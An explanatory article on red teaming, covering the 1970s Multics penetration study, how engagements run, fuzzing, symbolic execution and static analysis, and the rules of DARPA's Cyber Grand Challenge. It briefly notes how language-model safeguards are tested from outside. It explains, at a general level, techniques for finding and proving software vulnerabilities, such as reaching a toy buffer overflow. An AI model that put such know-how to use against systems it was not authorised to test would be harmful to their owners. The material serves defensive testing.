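# Red teaming of software and AI systems, and the DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge

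## What is a red team, and what can it see of the system it tests?

A red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before a real adversary does. The US government commissioned such attacks on computers in the 1960s, companies later took up the practice, and developers of artificial intelligence now apply it to their models. For most of that history the attackers were people. In 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which machines attacked and defended programs with no human help.

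According to the *red team* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a red team should demonstrate what a successful attack would do to the organisation and what works for the defenders, known as the blue team. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* entry adds that the blue team must defend against attack over a significant period, in a realistic operating environment and under set rules.

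Red teaming overlaps with audits, benchmarks and vulnerability scans. An auditor compares a system with a list of requirements, or reads through it looking for a known kind of mistake. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks for comparing systems. A vulnerability scan automatically checks a system against a catalogue of known vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use to make a system do what its owner forbids. In all three, someone decides what to check before the test begins. A red team starts from a goal, such as reading a protected file, and may pursue it by any method the owner has not ruled out. When one method fails, the team tries another. This freedom makes results hard to compare, because a second team with different habits may find other flaws, or none.

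### Tiger teams and the attack on Multics

The practice grew out of time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once from separate terminals. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger's *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997), universities mainly wanted to keep one user's program from accidentally overwriting another's, while the armed forces worried about deliberate attacks. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency told a computer conference that programs "must be considered to be hostile", and that a system therefore had to stop illegal reading as well as illegal writing. By then the Rand Corporation, a research institute, had run some penetration studies of early time-sharing systems for the government.

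That October the Pentagon set up a task force led by Rand's Willis Ware, which produced the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), usually called the Ware report. The report dealt mostly with how to design and run a secure system, but it also acknowledged that operating systems were too large to test under every possible condition. Roger Schell, an Air Force major, thought it described many problems but offered few solutions, and in 1972 he commissioned a second study from a panel led by the consultant James Anderson.

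The panel was concerned about cost as well as espionage. No available computer could safely hold secret files alongside users not cleared to see them, so the Air Force ran separate machines for different levels of secrecy, at an estimated extra cost of $100 million a year. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, also reviewed the "tiger teams", groups of specialists who had been breaking into such systems to show how weak they were. Every known attempt had succeeded, but he was sceptical of the method because the outcome depended heavily on who was on the team, and repairing the flaws that a team found gave no assurance that it had found them all. If a team failed to get in, the security of the system was still unknown.

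Schell then took part in such an attack himself. The Air Force was considering Multics, a time-sharing system that ran on Honeywell computers, for a Pentagon data centre that handled secret and top secret work. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) recall that Honeywell had turned down a proposal to improve Multics' security, saying the system was already secure enough. The attack was meant to provide evidence that it wasn't. According to *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974), they aimed to find one vulnerability each in hardware, software and operating procedures, and found more than that using less than half of one person's time.

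One of the software flaws Karger and Schell found was in how Multics checked pointers. Multics sorted programs into rings of privilege. When an ordinary user's program asked a program in the innermost, most privileged ring to do some work, it passed a pointer, the address where the answer should be written. A checking routine first followed the pointer to make sure the user had the right to write there. Karger and Schell built a pointer that changed when the machine followed it. The checking routine followed it to a permitted address and approved the request. The privileged program then followed it to a different address and wrote into memory the user had no right to change. The design rule that every such request must pass a check was sound, but the programmers who implemented it had overlooked one class of pointer.

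A few flaws like this one let the two men impersonate any user, including administrators, and then alter the records that might have exposed them. They concluded that Multics was not secure, though it was better built than other systems of its time.

The Multics work also illustrates how red teaming differs from audits and scans. Honeywell's system had at one point stopped locking a register (a small store inside the processor) that some privileged code relied on. The code was then audited for places that still assumed the lock. Karger and Schell guessed that an audit of so much code would be incomplete, so they looked for a place it had missed and found one. They also ran a program similar to a scanner, called the subverter, which tried a forbidden operation about once a minute for 1,100 operating hours. While experimenting with it, they noticed an odd sequence of instructions that made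 the processor skip its access check. An engineer's modification had introduced the error, and Honeywell indicated that the same modification had since been made to the processors at every other site.

Audits also succeed sometimes. Karger and Schell planted a trap door, hidden code that lets in anyone who knows the key, in the software for the next Multics machine. They made it harmless, and confirmed that Honeywell had unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon. It was discovered during a security audit at General Motors, about a year after their report. The Multicians, the community around the system, deny on a history page that anyone ever discovered a back door in that model. Karger and Schell are probably more reliable on this point, since they planted the trap door.

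### The course of an engagement

Most of the stages of a modern engagement already appear in the Multics work. Suppose a company wants to test its login service, which consists of the web page where users enter a name and password and the program behind it that grants or denies access to the account.

The company and the team first agree on a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill and money they have. The attacker might be a stranger with a list of stolen passwords, or a paying customer who wants to read someone else's account. The choice affects which defences are useful. Military computer centres had long assumed an attacker outside the building, so they relied on guards, locks and encrypted lines. Anderson's panel instead assumed a malicious user who had a legitimate terminal and could write programs, and guards and locks were of little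 use against such a user.

The rules of engagement are the agreed limits of the test: which systems the team may attack, by what means, and when it must stop. For the login service, they might restrict the team to dummy accounts and include a phone number to call if the site slows down. Limits are needed because tests can do damage. Karger and Schell practiced on a Multics machine at the Rome Air Development Center before they attacked the one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but they still crashed the MIT machine twice through typing errors. The rules also determine whether the defenders know about the test. The Multics maintenance staff did not know, and they blamed one crash on a faulty disk.

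The team next does reconnaissance, learning what it can about the target before trying to break anything, such as which software the login page runs on, how the error messages are worded, and what happens when a customer forgets a password.

The team then looks for a flaw. Karger and Schell would suppose there was a weakness in some general area, then check whether it existed. People still work in much the same way. Testers now also use automated techniques, mainly fuzzing (running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for failures) and symbolic execution (treating the input as a set of unknowns and solving for values that reach a chosen point in the code).

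The team has to prove that a suspected flaw is real. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to achieve an attacker's aim. The Multics evaluation divided the work into three steps: identifying a flaw, confirming it by getting at some data without authorisation, however crudely, and building tools that made the attack convenient. For one flaw in the newer Multics machine, these steps took less than five working hours in total. On the login service, a tester might suspect that the password-reset page accepts any number of guesses at its code. The tester has a finding after getting into a dummy account that way.

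A red team's work is most easily wasted at the reporting stage. In September 1973 Karger and Schell demonstrated a flaw to Honeywell by making an illegal message appear on the operator's console at its plant in Phoenix, but Honeywell did not identify the cause until March 1974. A demonstration proves that a flaw exists but may give the maker little idea where it is, so a useful report sets out the steps and the conditions under which they work. Somebody also has to keep track of the flaws that remain unfixed. Jerome Saltzer did this at MIT, where he circulated *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes* (Saltzer, 1974), which covered the security problems that his group had verified but nobody had yet repaired. The National Bureau of Standards sent its own lists of specific flaws to the manufacturers, who were usually in the best position to fix them.

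The last steps are repair and retest. The shifting pointer shows why the retest is necessary. MIT closed that hole in February 1973, independently of the Air Force team, by requiring one field in every pointer to be zero. Karger and Schell thought the repair crude because it stopped that particular trick but left the general problem of checking requests unsolved. The machine at Rome had not received the update, and the attack still worked there. A retest therefore has to try variations on the original attack, on the copies of the system that people use.

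Security specialists practise parts of this sequence in contests known as capture the flag (CTF). The flag is a string of text inside a deliberately vulnerable program, and a team shows that it broke in by producing the string. The first widely recognised contest took place in 1996 at DEF CON, a hacker convention. In the "jeopardy" form, teams solve separate puzzles for points. In the attack-defence form, every team runs the same set of vulnerable services. Each team must patch its own copies and keep them available, so it can't protect a weak service by switching it off. At the same time, it must repeatedly break into the other teams' copies to collect flags. DARPA built the Cyber Grand Challenge on the attack-defence form. The organisers of a contest know that the flaws are there, so a team that finds nothing has certainly missed something. In an engagement on a real login service, nobody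 knows beforehand whether there are flaws to find, so finding nothing doesn't show that the team missed something.

### What the tester can see

How quickly a red team makes progress depends a good deal on how much of the target its members can see. Testers distinguish three levels of access.

In black-box testing, the red team can work only with the system's inputs and outputs. If they are testing a login service, they can enter names and passwords, read the replies and time them. They may notice that the service takes slightly longer to reject a login when the name belongs to a real customer, which would let an attacker work out who has an account. They can only guess at the reason for the delay.

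Grey-box testing gives the testers some inside information, such as which parts of the program an input reached. They can now see that nearly all names take the same path through the code, while names with an unusual character trigger a conversion routine that no other input reaches. They still cannot read that routine, but they know to focus their tests on it.

White-box testing gives testers full inside access, which for software means the source code. They can read the conversion routine line by line. They can also find things that typing into the page would probably never reveal, such as a maintenance account that a programmer created years ago and forgot.

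Real tests do not always fit one level. Karger and Schell identified flaws largely by reading listings of the Multics software, which is white-box work. But they had no complete schematic of the processor, so they never established exactly why it skipped its access check. Inside information can also mislead. One of their listings was out of date, and an attack they planned from it hit the wrong instruction and crashed the system.

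Testers may have more or less access to a system than a real attacker has. An owner may sensibly give a team source code that outsiders do not have, because the team has perhaps two weeks while an attacker may have a year, and reading the code makes up some of the difference. It is more dangerous for the testers to have less access than the attacker. If a former employee kept a copy of the login program, a black-box test that finds nothing is weak evidence of what that person could do. Karger and Schell held that keeping vulnerabilities secret does not protect a system that contains them. To interpret a result, a reader therefore needs to know both the attacker in the threat model and the access that the testers had.

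### Language models, weights and safeguards

The same vocabulary applies to AI, though what counts as the inside of the system is different. A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and calculates how likely each possible next fragment is. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation to produce answers, essays or computer code. The calculation depends on the model's weights, which in a large model are many billions of numbers. Developers set them by training, a process that adjusts the numbers a little at a time until the model's output comes closer to the examples or behaviour they want. White-box access to a model means access to the weights and to the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a particular input. A person can rarely look at a weight and say what it does, as they could with a line of source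 code.

A model trained on a large part of the internet can often produce text that its developer does not want, such as help with a crime. Developers use safeguards to try to prevent this. They train the model to refuse certain requests, which builds some safeguards into its weights. They also run separate programs that inspect the model's inputs and outputs or flag suspicious use for a person to review. A tester who types into a chat window tests all of these safeguards together and usually cannot tell which one produced a refusal.

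## How do testers find flaws in software from outside and from inside?

After studying its target, a red team searches it for flaws, and programs now do much of this work. The main techniques are random fuzzing, coverage-guided fuzzing, symbolic execution and static analysis. A tester can do random fuzzing black-box because it needs only a way to send input and notice a failure. The other techniques need some information about the code, which they use in different ways.

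A small program illustrates the differences. Suppose it receives messages of exactly 100 bytes, where each byte is a number from 0 to 255 that can stand for one letter. The program checks whether the first four bytes spell OPEN. If they don't, it replies that the message is unknown and stops. If they do, it copies the other 96 bytes into a buffer, an area of memory reserved for them, but the buffer holds only 64. The last 32 bytes overwrite whatever the program keeps next to the buffer. Often the program crashes, but an attacker who chooses those 32 bytes carefully may be able to take control of it, so testers look hard for such buffer overflows.

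### Random fuzzing

Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, trace the idea to a stormy night when one of them was using a Unix computer over a telephone line. Rain on the line added stray characters to what he typed, and he was surprised that they crashed basic programs people used every day. Barton Miller set the idea as a project for his graduate course in the autumn of 1988, according to his fuzz testing page at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The study appeared in a computing journal in December 1990.

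The group wrote a program called fuzz that produced random characters, and another that passed them to interactive software such as text editors as if someone were typing. A script ran each utility on the random text and then checked for the file that Unix writes when a program crashes. For most utilities, the streams were 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 characters long and could include unprintable characters, the zero byte or both. The group recorded each run as a crash, a hang or a success, and counted any normal exit as a success without checking whether the output was right.

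The group tested 88 utilities across seven versions of Unix, though it tried only one utility on one of the versions. On each of the other six, it tested between 49 and 85 utilities, and between 24.5% and 33.3% of them crashed or hung. Both of the most popular screen editors were among the programs that failed. IBM's AIX, which had been through commercial product testing, had the lowest failure rate, but Miller and colleagues thought it was about as prone to these errors as the rest.

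They then read the source code to find the causes. Many of the crashes happened because a program wrote past the end of an array, the same mistake as in the toy program. A sorting utility called tsort, for instance, read words of any length into spaces of 50 characters. The file transfer program crashed because it used a standard input routine that cannot limit how much it reads. The Internet worm, which had recently spread through many Unix machines, got in through the same routine. So a crash caused by meaningless text could mark a place where an attacker might break in.

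The toy program would probably have survived these tests. A random message begins with the right four bytes with probability (1/256)^4, or about one in 4.3 billion. A fuzzer that sends 10,000 messages a second would need about five days on average. If the fixed value were eight bytes long, it would need about 58 million years. Longer streams of random text don't help, because only the first four bytes count. Random fuzzing works best on flaws that are easy to reach, in programs that start processing almost any input.

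Such flaws still exist. *Fuzzing Like It's 1989* (2018) describes how engineers at the security company Trail of Bits looked for bugs in up-to-date versions of Ubuntu Linux with the same tools Miller's group had used.

### Coverage feedback

A fuzzer can get much further if it knows which parts of the program each input reached. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), written by Michal Zalewski, made this approach popular, and a group of volunteers now maintains a successor called AFL++. Leaving out refinements, the fuzzer works in a loop:

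1. It starts with a queue of one or more sample inputs, called seeds.
2. It takes an input from the queue and changes it slightly, for example by flipping a few bits, adding a small number or inserting a value that often causes trouble, such as the largest integer the machine can store. Later it piles up random changes and splices inputs together.
3. It runs the program on the changed input and records the route that the run took through the code.
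4. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input for the tester. If the run reached something new, the input joins the queue. Otherwise the fuzzer throws it away.
5. It goes back to the queue and repeats.

AFL++'s *Technical Details* explains that AFL decides whether a run did something new by recording edges, meaning jumps from one block of code to another. A run through blocks A, B, C, D and E uses different edges from a run through A, B, D, C and E, even though both cover the same blocks. This matters because security flaws often depend on things happening in an unexpected order. At every branch, the compiler inserts a few instructions that add one to a counter for the edge just taken. AFL sorts the counts into ranges (1, 2, 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 15 and so on), so running a block twice instead of once counts as new, but running a loop 48 times instead of 47 does not.

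The same document reports a controlled comparison of fuzzers given different amounts of information about GNU patch, a program that reads a list of edits and applies them to a text file. Each session began with a dummy text file that was not a list of edits. The blind fuzzer got no feedback but ran for about as many rounds as the guided ones.

| What guided the fuzzer | Blocks of code reached | Most advanced input it produced |
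|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting file only) | 156 | none |
| Nothing (blind fuzzing) | 228 | first four bytes of an edit list |
| New blocks | 855 | an almost valid edit list |
| New edges | 1,452 | an edit list with one section |
| New edges and counts (AFL) | 1,765 | an edit list with four sections |

The fuzzer had no description of the file format. It built up an edit list by chance, one piece at a time, keeping each piece in the queue because it made the program run new code.

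These figures come from the tool's own documentation and cover one program, with no sign that anyone repeated the sessions. The gap was smaller in a second experiment, where a simplified fuzzer that started from a valid edit list reached 1,452 blocks with feedback and 1,101 without. The starting file mattered even more in an independent test. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) reports 24-hour runs of AFL on the video program FFmpeg, with coverage feedback on and off. Runs that started from an empty file found a median of 382.5 crashing inputs with feedback and none without. Runs that started from one valid video found a median of 102 with feedback and 5,000 without. The round 5,000 may be a limit on how many crashes the tool recorded, and many of those inputs may have triggered the same bug. Still, feedback seems to help most when the tester cannot supply a realistic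 starting input.

Plain coverage feedback doesn't help at first on the toy program. The processor can compare all four bytes in a single instruction, so a message that starts with OPEX takes the same edge as one that starts with ZZZZ. The fuzzer discards both and still has to guess all four bytes at once, at odds of one in 4.3 billion.

In August 2016 a programmer or group using the name laf-intel proposed a fix in *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations*. The compiler rewrites a comparison so that AFL can work out the fixed value by itself. *AFL++* (Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues, 2020) describes this as splitting one large comparison into a chain of single-byte comparisons. The toy program now checks for O, then P, then E, then N, with a branch after each. A message that starts with O takes a new edge, so the fuzzer keeps it and varies it until a version starts with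 OP, then does the same for the remaining letters.

Feedback lets the fuzzer find the four bytes one at a time. At best, if it always changes the right byte and tries each value in turn, it needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 trials, compared with 2^32 possible combinations of all four bytes. A cruder fuzzer starts each try from its best message so far and sets one random byte of the 100 to a random value. It makes the right change once in 25,600 tries on average, so it needs about 100,000 tries to find all four bytes, which takes about ten seconds at 10,000 messages a second.

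Fioraldi and colleagues describe another way past the check, used by a fuzzer called RedQueen. The fuzzer records both values in each comparison the program makes. If the program compares ZZZZ with OPEN, the fuzzer finds ZZZZ in the message and replaces it with OPEN. This takes only a few tries and works even if the program doesn't check byte by byte.

Fioraldi and colleagues tested a selection of these techniques and found that each one helped on some programs and hurt on others. AFL++ leaves the splitting off by default, according to its *README.laf-intel.md*. The order in which a fuzzer takes inputs from its queue is another such choice. AFL++ ranks them roughly by size multiplied by running time, according to a course chapter from the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

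Inserting counters and splitting comparisons is easiest when the tester can compile the program from its source code, even if nobody reads that code. A tester who has only the finished program can run it inside an emulator that adds the counters as it goes, but Nagy, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues report in *Breaking Through Binaries* that this kind of fuzzing is slower than fuzzing a program compiled from source, and that the added instructions can do less.

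### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution tests a program without guessing inputs. Course slides from Stony Brook University (2023) illustrate it with a program that reads a number, doubles it and fails if the result is 12. A symbolic executor treats the input as an unknown, λ, rather than a particular number as in an ordinary run, so the doubled value is 2λ. When the program checks for 12, the executor follows both paths, one where 2λ = 12 and one where 2λ ≠ 12.

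A path's condition is the set of requirements an input must meet to follow that path. The executor passes the condition to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities. Here the solver returns λ = 6, and a tester can run the real program on 6 and watch it fail. KLEE, a widely used research tool, writes one test input for each distinct path, according to Portland State University's *Fuzzing and Symbolic Execution*.

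For the toy program, the executor treats the 100 bytes as unknowns x1 to x100. The path to the faulty copy requires x1 = O, x2 = P, x3 = E and x4 = N. The solver finds these values in one step, without relying on luck, which gives a message that causes the overflow. It would still take one step if the condition had eight or eighty letters.

A program with many branches can have too many paths to examine. Each independent test of the input can double the number of paths, so n tests give up to 2^n, or fewer if some combinations of results contradict each other. Researchers call this growth path explosion. Suppose the toy program, before it looks for OPEN, counts how many of the other 96 bytes are capital letters. Each byte either is a capital or is not, so this harmless loop has 2^96 paths, or about 8 followed by 28 zeros. An executor that follows one path at a time may still find the overflow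 early, since every path through the loop reaches the check for OPEN. But it could never examine all the paths, which it would have to do to rule out flaws that appear on only a few of them.

The extra loop adds little work for a fuzzer. Each run follows one path and takes a tiny fraction of a second, and the loop only changes the counts AFL records for a few edges. This is probably much of the reason such a crude method does so well. Klees and colleagues cite a test in which AFL found 68 bugs in 24 hours, while angr, a symbolic executor, found 16 in the same set of programs.

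Some conditions defeat both tools. If the toy program compared a cryptographic hash of the four bytes, a scrambled summary designed to be impractical to reverse, the solver could not usefully solve the resulting equation. Splitting the comparison would not help the fuzzer, which could not build on a message whose hash began correctly because the next change to the message would scramble the whole hash.

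In practice, testers combine the two. In concolic execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic"), a tool runs the program on a real input and collects the conditions along that one path, which limits the number of paths. Portland State University's notes recommend fuzzing the easily reached code first, then using the solver for the few checks where the fuzzer gets stuck. Driller, a tool used in the Cyber Grand Challenge, worked this way.

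### Static analysis

A static analyser examines a program's code without running it and looks for places that might break a rule. For buffer overflows, the rule is that a copy must not be larger than its destination. In the toy program, the analyser reports the line that copies 96 bytes into a 64-byte space. It can do this without working out the letters OPEN, and the 2^96 paths through the counting loop don't matter if it checks only the sizes.

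The report does not include a message that triggers the overflow, so the tester still has to work out whether anyone could send one. If another part of the program already rejects every message that begins with the letter O, the faulty copy can never run. An analyser that examines only the copying routine will report it anyway, and the tester will spend time on a false alarm.

A better analyser could avoid this mistake by keeping track of what the earlier code lets through, but the more it tracks, the closer it comes to symbolic execution and the more computation it needs. Alan Turing's 1936 proof about whether programs halt also implies that no analyser can decide correctly, for every program, whether a given line will ever run. The designer therefore has to choose which kind of error to accept. Reporting everything the analyser cannot prove safe gives the tester a long list of warnings,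 many of them false, but leaving out the doubtful cases means missing real flaws.

A fuzzer can't find flaws in code it never reaches, but each crash it finds comes with the input that caused it, so there is usually little doubt that something is wrong. The Multics evaluation separated identifying a flaw from confirming it, and static analysis mostly does the first. AFL's documentation describes static analysis and symbolic execution as very promising in experiments but hampered in practical use by poor reliability and speed, though this is an old judgement from the maker of a competing tool. When testers have the source code and time to check the warnings, static analysis can cover rarely used routines that fuzzers are unlikely to exercise.

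### How much a fuzzer's score means

Researchers have proposed many improvements to fuzzing, and for each one they have to show that their fuzzer beats the others. Klees and colleagues examined 32 papers published between 2012 and 2018 and found problems in every evaluation. To see whether the problems mattered, they used more than 50,000 hours of processor time to compare AFL with AFLFast, a variant that devotes more testing to rarely taken paths.

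Chance greatly affected the results. On nm, a utility that lists the names defined in a compiled program, AFLFast found a median of about 1,250 crashing inputs over 30 runs, compared with about 400 for AFL. But one run of AFL found just over 1,200 and one run of AFLFast found around 800, so a tester who ran each only once could have concluded that AFL was better. Of the 32 papers, 17 did not report the number of runs, and Klees and colleagues inferred that each of those papers relied on a single run.

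The choice of starting file could also remove the difference between the two fuzzers. AFLFast's large lead on nm came from runs that began with an empty file. When the runs began with a small valid program, AFLFast found a median of 24 crashing inputs and AFL found 23. With three other sample files, AFLFast led 4 to 0 after 6 hours, but AFL led 14 to 8 after 24 hours.

Red teams also have to decide how long to run a fuzzer, because stopping early can miss flaws. On gif2png, an image converter, the median run of the fuzzer AFL, starting from an empty file, had found no crashing inputs after 13 hours but 39 after 24 hours. A tester who stopped after one night could easily have reported that the program seemed sound.

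Fuzzers produce many inputs that crash a program through the same bug, so AFL counts a crash as unique only if its route through the code differs in certain ways from those of earlier crashes. Klees and colleagues examined 57,142 such crashes from a utility called cxxfilt. They built 812 later versions of the program, ran every input on each version and noted which repair stopped the crash. Nine repairs stopped the crashes for all but about a hundred of the inputs. Grouping the crashes by the chain of function calls active when the program crashed worked better, but it still gave 595 groups for the nine bugs, and about 16% of the groups mixed crashes from different bugs.

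Every run found the same three of those nine bugs, and no run found more than five of the other six. Only two of the inputs triggered the rarest bug. A tester is therefore likely to learn more from several separate runs than from more crashes in a single run, and a large number of crashes is poor evidence that the fuzzer has been thorough.

These warnings had a limited effect. In *SoK*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023 and found that 63% used no statistical test and 55% ran fewer than ten trials in at least one experiment. They also tried to reproduce claims from eight papers and could not fully confirm them. The eight are not a fair sample, since the reviewers picked papers whose evaluations had caught their attention. One of them presented MemLock, a fuzzer meant to find inputs that exhaust a program's memory. On three programs, MemLock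 produced far more "unique" crashes than AFL, but the reviewers traced MemLock's crashes to three bugs, while AFL had found four.

Counting CVEs, the public identifiers given to vulnerabilities, is not a safe substitute, though researchers often report how many resulted from their fuzzer's findings. Schloegel and colleagues looked up 339 of them. Developers had fixed or at least acknowledged 43% and ignored 20%. Developers or the registry had rejected another 11% as invalid or duplicates. The remaining 26% were still confidential, so 58% of those that could be checked held up. Some of the ignored reports concerned projects abandoned years before. Others described faults that would gain an attacker little, such as a memory leak in a program that runs for a moment and then exits.

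### What people still do

All of these tools need some sign that a program has broken a rule. Miller's group looked for crashes and hangs, and testers have since added other signs. A compiler can insert checks, called sanitizers, that stop a program at an illegal memory access that might otherwise go unnoticed. A tester can also run two programs that should give the same answer and look for inputs on which their outputs differ.

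None of this would catch the flaw in the login service whose password-reset page accepts unlimited guesses at the reset code. The page never crashes and does what its programmer wrote, so only someone who knows what a reset code is for can see that the page should limit guesses. Testers call this a logic flaw. The shifting pointer in Multics was a similar case, because the machine carried out every instruction correctly.

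A tester can sometimes turn such knowledge into a check that a tool can use. For example, if the rule is that no reply may contain another customer's data, a fuzzer can search for replies that do. But someone has to think of the rule first, and many flaws exist because no one thought of the rule they break.

People are also better at seeing how small faults combine. The login service replies slightly more slowly to a real customer's name, which a developer might dismiss as trivial. But an attacker could use the delay to identify real customers and then guess their reset codes. The service never crashes, and a fuzzer that keeps only inputs that reach new code could easily discard the one that caused the slow reply, because the difference is in the timing.

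People can use a failure found by a tool to find another, as Miller and colleagues did in the 1989 study. One random string crashed csh, a program that reads and carries out users' commands. They worked out that csh was passing the user's text to a printing routine, which took part of it as an instruction about how many characters wide to print a number. They then wrote a second string by hand that asked for a width of more than 888 million characters, and most versions of csh hung while printing the spaces. It was the only failure in the study that random testing had not produced.

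People still make many of the decisions about fuzzing, even when the fuzzer runs unattended. Google continuously fuzzes more than 1,200 open-source projects, as Schloegel and colleagues note, and *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) draws on a million fuzzing sessions. At that scale, someone must choose which parts of a program to focus on. Directed fuzzers concentrate on places picked in advance, such as code that looks error-prone, and *SoK* (2025), a different survey from the one on evaluation, assesses methods for picking them. AFL++ lets experienced testers write their own rules for changing inputs, which helps when a program accepts only a complicated format. *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (2026) reviews research on the role people play in fuzzing, while other researchers combine fuzzers with language models, hoping to automate more of that role.

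## What were the rules of the Cyber Grand Challenge, and how was it scored?

People usually choose a fuzzer's targets, interpret its crashes and repair the flaws. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, DARPA wanted machines to do all of this themselves because it thought people were too slow. When DARPA (2013) announced the contest, it said that patching a newly discovered flaw took days. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, and the agency hoped that automation might change the term to "zero-second".

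According to DARPA's *CGC Rules* (2014), vulnerability scanners, intrusion detectors and security patches all depended on knowledge that human analysts had gained by studying software. An autonomous defender would have to gain that knowledge itself, so each team had to build a cyber reasoning system (CRS), a machine that finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities without human help. In a legal notice of December 2013, DARPA set the goal of combining the speed and scale of automation with reasoning better than that of human experts.

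### From over 100 teams to seven

DARPA invited some teams based on written proposals and paid part of their costs. Other eligible teams could join an open track at their own expense. DARPA (2014) counted 35 registered teams at the kickoff event in June 2014, most of them on the open track. The total passed 100 before registration closed that November, and 28 teams reached the qualifier. The prizes in the final were $2 million, $1 million and $750,000.

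The qualifier took place over the internet on 3 June 2015. The machines had 24 hours to work on 131 programs they had never seen before, all with deliberate vulnerabilities. They received the compiled programs without source code, and some came with a short recording of network traffic, from which a machine could try to infer the program's purpose. For each program, a machine could submit a patched version and a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that demonstrates a flaw to a referee. In the qualifier, a PoV had to crash the original program in a way that suggested memory corruption, for example by making it access forbidden memory. *House Rules*, in which Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) explain how they designed the scoring, describes the qualifier as an approximation of one round of the final.

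DARPA had to decide what counted as human help. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016), team members could restart a crashed server during the qualifier. They could also fix a programming error in their machine, provided they did not learn how by analysing the challenge programs. Anyone who had studied those programs could no longer modify the machine. For the final, DARPA considered allowing breaks for debugging, but after public comment it ruled that every round would run without human intervention.

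Five of the qualifier's challenges were diagnostic and did not count towards the ranking. DARPA published an encrypted list of them the day before the event and released the key afterwards, so anyone could check that it had not chosen which challenges to exclude after seeing the results.

The seven highest-scoring teams went on to the final. They included ForAllSecure, a security start-up, and Shellphish, a hacking team from the University of California, Santa Barbara. Shellphish had built its machine for the qualifier in two and a half weeks.

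### DECREE

The challenge programs ran on DECREE (the DARPA Experimental Cyber Research Evaluation Environment), an operating system that DARPA built on top of Linux for the contest. Programs use system calls to request services from an operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. Linux has hundreds of system calls, but DECREE had only seven, according to *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017): end the program, send data, receive data, wait for data, obtain memory, release memory and get random bytes. A program could not store files. *Your tool works better than mine?* (Trail of Bits, 2016) adds that DECREE had no threads (parallel strands of work within one program), no shared memory and no signals (which let an operating system interrupt a program).

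The short list of calls helped most with symbolic execution. A symbolic executor needs a model of how each system call may change the program's data. If a program opens a file, the executor has to allow for the file being missing, being empty or containing anything. Modelling seven calls is manageable, but modelling hundreds accurately would have taken each team a lot of work that had little to do with finding flaws.

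The lack of storage made results easier to repeat. DECREE started a fresh copy of the program for each network connection and discarded it afterwards, so nothing one user did could affect the next. The program's behaviour depended almost entirely on the data it received over that connection and on its random bytes, so a machine that found a crashing input could run it again and usually get much the same result. Many members of Team Shellphish thought DECREE was the main reason the contest was possible with the technology of the time.

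DARPA also wanted a safe place for experiments. When it released DECREE in 2014, it described it as a platform for small test programs that were incompatible with any other software, so an exploit from the contest would not have worked directly against an ordinary computer. The challenge programs also used no known network protocol. This kept teams from relying on stored facts about existing software, so each machine had to work out what a program did.

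These simplifications limit what we can learn from the contest about ordinary software. Price and colleagues acknowledge that the challenges were simple services, much smaller than most real ones. All the programs were written in C-family languages, and their deliberate flaws were memory-handling errors, such as buffer overflows. A machine could in principle earn credit for any flaw it found, but only if the referee's instruments could detect the flaw's effect. The password-reset flaw in the login service, for example, would have earned no credit.

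### The final, round by round

The final took place in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, alongside DEF CON, on a network with no outside connection. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, records 96 rounds, numbered 0 to 95, in a little over nine hours. By its times, a round and the short break after it took about 5 minutes 45 seconds on average. Team Shellphish instead give 95 rounds, and DARPA's summary page, *CGC*, gives a length of nearly twelve hours.

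Each machine defended its own copy of every active challenge. DARPA introduced 82 challenges over the day, with no more than 30 active at once. It planned to keep each challenge in play for at least ten rounds but did not tell the machines when the challenge would be withdrawn. A machine could send the referee PoVs against its six opponents, patched versions of its own programs, and filters to block suspicious network traffic, and the referee ran them all. A machine could launch a PoV at most ten times per round against each service of each opponent, a limit meant to stop teams from flooding each other with traffic.

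A crash was no longer enough to prove a vulnerability. The final accepted two types of PoV:

- **Type 1, a controlled crash.** The PoV first obtained two numbers from the referee. It then had to crash the opponent's program with one number in the instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction, and the other in a second register. An attacker who can do this can often make the program run code of the attacker's choice, and Type 1 stood in for that kind of attack. To do this to the toy program from the discussion of fuzzing, a machine would have to work out which of the 32 surplus bytes, if any, overwrite an address that the program will later jump to, and set those bytes to the agreed number. It would also have to get the other number into the second register.
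- **Type 2, a leak.** Each program had a page of secret bytes at a fixed place in its memory, and the bytes changed every time the program started. The PoV had to make the program reveal four consecutive bytes from that page, then pass them to the referee. This stood in for stealing a secret. A correct answer was strong evidence of a leak but not certain proof: one team's machine sometimes submitted random guesses, and one of them was right.

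Patches took longer to take effect than attacks. If a machine submitted a PoV in round 10, the referee ran it in round 11. If it submitted a patch in round 10, its service was down for all of round 11 and earned nothing, and the patched version went live in round 12. When DARPA introduced a new challenge, attacks could begin in its second round, but no patch could be live before its fourth.

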